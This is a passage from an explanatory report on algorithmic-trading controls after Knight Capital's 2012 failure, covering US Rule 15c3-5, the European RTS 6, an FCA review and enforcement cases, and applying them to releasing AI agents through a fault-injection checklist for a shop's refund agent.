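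Later reviews had the same weakness, partly because of how Knight had written its procedures. Staff disagreed about whether some procedures required evaluating the controls or only confirming that they existed. One procedure was meant to cover whether the controls were reasonable, but it left out those that reject duplicate orders and those that reject orders above a firm-wide capital threshold.

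The rule also requires a written description of the controls, and Knight spent a year trying to complete one. The September 2011 draft omitted the Electronic Trading Group, which produced a significant share of Knight's orders. Knight added its Lead Market Making desk only in July 2012, although the desk had made erroneous trades in the preceding months. Reviewers had to spend considerable time correcting the description before they could evaluate any control.

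A senior member of each business unit approved the reviews, and eight senior employees signed statements for the chief executive. He then certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when he should have certified that its controls did comply. The SEC treated this as a violation but accepted that it was an unintended drafting error. The reviews mattered much more than the wording, because a correctly worded certificate would have been false and would not have blocked any orders. All the signatures relied on the same reviews, so the later ones added little evidence.

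### The $7.5 million loss in October 2011

Knight had a warning nine months before the router failed. One weekend in October 2011, it used test data to practice recovering from a disaster. On Monday morning, the Lead Market Making desk was still using that data to generate quotes automatically, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million.

Knight restricted the system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added a check of the test data to its disaster recovery checklist. These repairs would probably have prevented the same error from happening again. But Knight did not ask whether a different fault could make another system send wrong orders, and it had no way to test whether its systems were relying on stale data. The next big error came from old code in a different system, where none of the repairs applied. A firm-wide limit on exposure could have reduced both losses because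 it applies whatever causes the bad orders.

A shop could make the same mistake if its refund agent followed an old policy from a saved note. Deleting the note would fix that case, but the shop should also ask how much the agent could have paid out if nobody had noticed.

### What the US and European rules require

In the US rule, published in the Code of Federal Regulations, paragraph (b) covers the controls and their documentation, and paragraph (e) covers reviews and certification. Its European counterpart, RTS 6, has much more detail about releases.

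| Subject | US Rule 15c3-5 | RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Written records** | Keep a description of the controls and a copy of the supervisory procedures. | Record each material change, when it was made, who made it and who approved it. |
| **Tests before release** | Not named. | Test in an environment separate from live trading. |
| **Approval of a release** | Not named. | A person designated by senior management authorises each new system and substantial update. |
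| **First live use** | Not named. | Set limits in advance on orders, positions, and the number of securities and exchanges. |
| **Review** | Review effectiveness at least once a year, and fix problems promptly. | Assess systems, governance and continuity plans every year, run stress tests, and remedy any deficiencies. |
| **Signature** | The chief executive certifies each year that the controls comply and that the review took place. | The risk function writes a validation report, internal audit checks it, and senior management approves it. |

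The SEC found that Knight violated paragraph (b) by lacking deployment procedures, even though the paragraph does not mention software releases. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* notes that this was the SEC's first case under the rule, that the agency had issued no formal guidance on it, and that some of the findings resembled a separate proposal on trading technology that had not yet been adopted. A firm reading the rule in early 2012 could therefore have missed the need for deployment procedures. Knight had less excuse for lacking a capital threshold, which the rule explicitly requires.

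The American rule has since come to rely more on testing in practice. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* describes periodic tests of the controls as the basis for the chief executive's certificate, and FINRA suggests that firms consider how they use those tests when they certify.

Europe's separate test environment protects the market from untested code, but it can't reveal a fault that exists only on the live servers. Knight's new router code worked on seven servers and would probably have passed a test there. RTS 6 partly addresses this by calling for cautious limits and closer monitoring when a firm first uses an algorithm, even if the algorithm has already worked well on another exchange.

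### What the FCA found in 2025

The UK kept RTS 6 after leaving the EU. For its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA read the latest self-assessments of ten firms that trade with their own money, then requested data and met the firms. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls. Most had a complete inventory of their algorithms. Firms generally released algorithms slowly, and some started with small pilot trades.

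The weaknesses were mostly in how firms managed and tested the controls:

- **Ownership.** Some firms had not clearly recorded who was responsible for their controls, or who was allowed to operate each algorithm.
- **Changes.** Some had out-of-date release policies or had not defined a "material" change, the kind that requires a review.
- **Testing.** Some simulations covered too few market conditions.
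- **Self-assessment.** Some firms left out parts of RTS 6 altogether, such as outsourced technology.
- **Bought-in algorithms.** Firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on the seller's simulations, and some did not understand well how the seller had developed them.

Unclear ownership can cause harm long after a release. At Citigroup, a threshold that staff loosened in 2020 was still in force in 2022 because nobody had reviewed it.

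Relying on a seller matters even more for agents, because most companies get their model from an outside provider. RTS 6 holds a trading firm fully responsible for software it buys and requires the firm to have enough knowledge and documentation to meet its duties. A company can learn only a little about how a provider trained a model, so it has to test the whole agent, including the company's own prompts, tools and limits.

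Some of the better firms looked for material changes that staff had wrongly classed as minor, and many gave an established algorithm a full review before using it in a new market. Agent teams could copy both habits. For example, an agent that has issued refunds safely for a year should get a full review before it starts paying suppliers.

The review shows that firms can have adequate limits and still manage them poorly. It can't show how often that leads to a loss, because the FCA did not publish the number of firms with each weakness or measure their errors and losses. In *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a response to a freedom of information request, the FCA said it had used attestations (formal statements by a firm) to make sure that two of the ten firms made progress.

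### Whether the rules reduced losses

There is good evidence that the US rule changed markets, but not that it reduced losses from errors. *Unfiltered market access and liquidity* (Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues, 2021) studied the change in November 2011, when brokers had to begin checking customers' orders against credit and capital thresholds. The checks slowed orders down and drove out some strategies that depended on speed. Firms that post prices could then update them more easily when news arrived, so they lost less to better-informed traders, and other investors' trading costs fell. This weakens the objection that compulsory checks make markets worse, but lower trading costs don't show that the checks prevent runaway orders.

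SEC economists studied price bands, which are meant to prevent trades too far from a share's recent price, and their data suggested no reduction in clearly erroneous trades. This is a reason for caution about checks at brokers, but it doesn't settle whether they work, because price bands operate across the market.

Enforcement cases show that some firms subject to the rule still had ineffective limits. The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) describes at least 15 market disruptions between late 2012 and mid-2014, most or all of them after Knight's failure. For one stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, Merrill Lynch allowed orders of up to 5 million shares, or about 63 days' trading. Two of its errors briefly cut a company's share price by 99%. Merrill Lynch paid a $12.5 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

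The same case contains some of the most direct evidence that enforcement can improve a control. Merrill Lynch had limits as high as 25 million shares on some strategies, and cut them to 50,000 after the SEC began investigating. By then the firm had been through more than a year of disruptions and was already required to review its controls every year, so the rule alone had not been enough.

The number of cases doesn't show whether errors became rarer, because it also depends on how hard regulators look, and an error that a control blocks rarely becomes public. Losses as large as Knight's are also too rare for a count to show a change. Suppose that, without the rule, one would happen every ten years on average. Even if the rule had no effect, there would be about a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of ten years with no such loss. The chance of 30 years without one would be about 5%.

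Fines are unlikely to be the main reason firms invest in controls. Bashur and Eckert (2021), in *10 Years On, SEC's Market Access Rule Still Lacks Clarity*, put total fines under the rule at about $80 million for its first decade, less than a fifth of what Knight lost in one morning. Fines matter more when a firm's error mostly hurts others, as when a bad order moves the price at which they trade.

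The evidence is strongest for individual controls. At Citigroup, hard blocks stopped more than half of the mistaken basket, regardless of why the firm had installed them. A company that releases an agent should therefore copy the controls and prove that they work, rather than rely on an annual certificate as proof.

### Legal duties for AI agents in December 2026

Few companies that release an agent have duties as specific as those in RTS 6. Their obligations depend mostly on their industry and what they use the agent for.

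The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Under its 2024 text, a company that uses such a system must assign competent people to oversee it. It must also monitor how the system works and keep its logs for at least six months. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment that White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates to 27 July that year. The new start dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*.

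The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the stand-alone high-risk uses. An agent that screens job applicants would probably be covered, while the shop's refund agent probably would not. The Act thus classifies these systems mainly by the decisions they affect, and much less by what they are authorized to do. A program that only scores loan applications may be subject to more requirements than an agent that can delete a company's database. New prohibitions took effect on 2 December 2026, but they concern sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

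In US finance, existing rules apply to AI as they do to any other tool. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) gives the example of Rule 3110, which requires a brokerage firm to have a supervisory system suited to its business. The report's suggestions about agents are optional. Firms "may wish to consider" how to track an agent's actions, restrict its behaviour and decide where a person should oversee it. In January 2026 FINRA was still asking firms how they approached agents, according to InvestmentNews.

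British regulators have also spoken in general terms. Rathi said in June that accountability for regulated activities must remain clear when agents transact, and that the FCA would publish examples of good and poor AI practice later in the year.

A trading agent can already fall under RTS 6, because the standard covers trading algorithms whether or not they use a language model. Its testing requirements exclude only algorithms that pick investments and leave people to execute the orders by hand. An investment firm that lets an agent send its own orders therefore needs a named approver, a separate test environment and limits set in advance. The firm is exempt from the testing requirements if the agent only recommends trades and a person places them, even if that person approves every recommendation without reading it.

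### A release checklist that causes faults on purpose

Knight's reviewers confirmed that controls existed. A stronger test is fault injection, where a team deliberately causes a fault and checks whether the controls respond. The checklist below is for the shop's refund agent, which runs on eight copies of the harness and has caps of $200 per refund and $5,000 per hour. Each of the first four faults could turn a small mistake into a large one, and the fifth comes from Knight's loss of October 2011.

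| Fault | How to cause it | Evidence that counts as a pass | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One server keeps the old version** | Install the release on seven copies, without telling the person who runs the version check. | The check names the eighth copy, none of 100 test tasks reaches it, and the release stays on hold. | Head of operations |
| **A duplicate request** | Send a $40 refund, hide the provider's confirmation, and send the request again from another copy. | The provider's records show one payment, and a refund for a different item in the same order still succeeds. | Owner of the payment gateway |
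| **A cumulative limit exceeded** | Send 40 refunds of $200 at once, five from each copy, while the provider delays its confirmations. | The provider pays exactly 25, and the log gives the hourly cap as the reason for the other 15 rejections. | Head of finance |
| **A runaway at full load** | Run the agent at twice its busiest hour of the past six months, then press the kill switch. | The provider receives no refund more than 15 seconds later, and staff account for every request in progress. | Head of risk |
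| **Leftover test data** | Load an old file of test orders in place of the current one. | The harness refuses to start, and the alert reaches the person on duty. | Owner of the order data |

A test of one control can pass because a different control blocked the requests. The shop also limits the agent to 20 refunds a minute, which would reject half of the 40 refunds before they reached the hourly cap. The tester has to raise the rate limit for this test and then confirm that it is back to normal. FINRA suggests that brokers consider whether they have automated controls to reverse temporary limit increases, and the shop could use such a control here.

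A broken check that rejects everything would pass any test that looks only for rejections. The duplicate test therefore includes a second, legitimate refund, and the cap test requires exactly 25 payments instead of "no more than 25".

The number of attempts also matters. If the system still sends tasks at random to all eight copies, a test of 20 tasks has about a 7% chance (⅞ to the power of 20) of never reaching the old copy and so missing the fault. With 100 tasks, the chance is about one in 600,000. The kill switch should also be tested repeatedly, because a switch that fails one time in ten has a 90% chance of passing a single test but less than a 5% chance of passing 29 in a row. Software can run that many trials overnight, but drills that involve staff will have to be less frequent.

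The 15-second target comes from the amount the shop is willing to lose. At 20 refunds a minute and $200 each, the agent could pay out $1,000 in 15 seconds. The test needs a full load because monitoring and cancellation may slow down when a system is busy, as PMON did at Knight. The doubled load matches the annual stress test in RTS 6.

### Checking that the live system is connected

The team should run these tests on a copy of the system that can pay only test orders. But a link that works in the copy may be missing from the live system, so the team also needs to run a small, safe test on the live system.

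Before the release serves any customers, the tester could set its live hourly cap to two cents and send three one-cent refunds on test orders. The gateway should reject the third, which would show that the live cap is connected to the live payment route. The test costs two cents. A similar test at Knight, with the 33 Account's $2 million limit lowered to a few dollars, would have shown that the system kept sending orders after the account passed its limit.

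The tester should repeat this for every route to the payment provider, because a limit that works on one route may not cover the others, as Citigroup's error in London showed.

### What a signature should mean

Each person in the last column of the table signs for one result. They should sign only after seeing the evidence, and none of them should have made the change being tested. One person, named in advance by senior management, then approves or refuses the whole release. In a small company the same person may have to sign for several tests, but the developer and the final approver should still be different people.

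The approval should state facts that someone else could check, including the release's identifier, the date of each test, the limits in force and where to find the provider's records. For example, "The hourly cap rejected the 26th refund" is better than "We have processes to limit refunds" because it is harder to sign by mistake and an investigator could later show whether it was true.

An approval should cover only the exact version that the team tested, so it lapses when anyone changes the model, rewords the prompt or widens a permission. The shop can run the automated tests after every change and repeat the staffed drills when a change affects the agent's authority, its gateway or its kill switch. It should also repeat the drills at least once a year. Repeating every drill after every prompt edit would be too slow, and staff would soon look for ways around the process.

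If a test fails shortly before a deadline, the approver will be under pressure to make an exception. The safest exception is to release the agent without the authority that the failed control was meant to limit. For example, if the kill switch takes two minutes to stop the agent instead of the required 15 seconds, the shop can still release the agent to draft refunds for staff to pay.

Even a strict checklist covers only the faults someone has thought of, and a team that knows the five tests may build a system that passes them but handles few other faults. Someone outside the team should therefore choose one extra fault for each release and keep it secret until the test. The SEC's settlement with Knight similarly required the firm to hire an independent consultant to examine its code deployment, its routers, its response to incidents and the automatic link between its capital thresholds and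 its orders.
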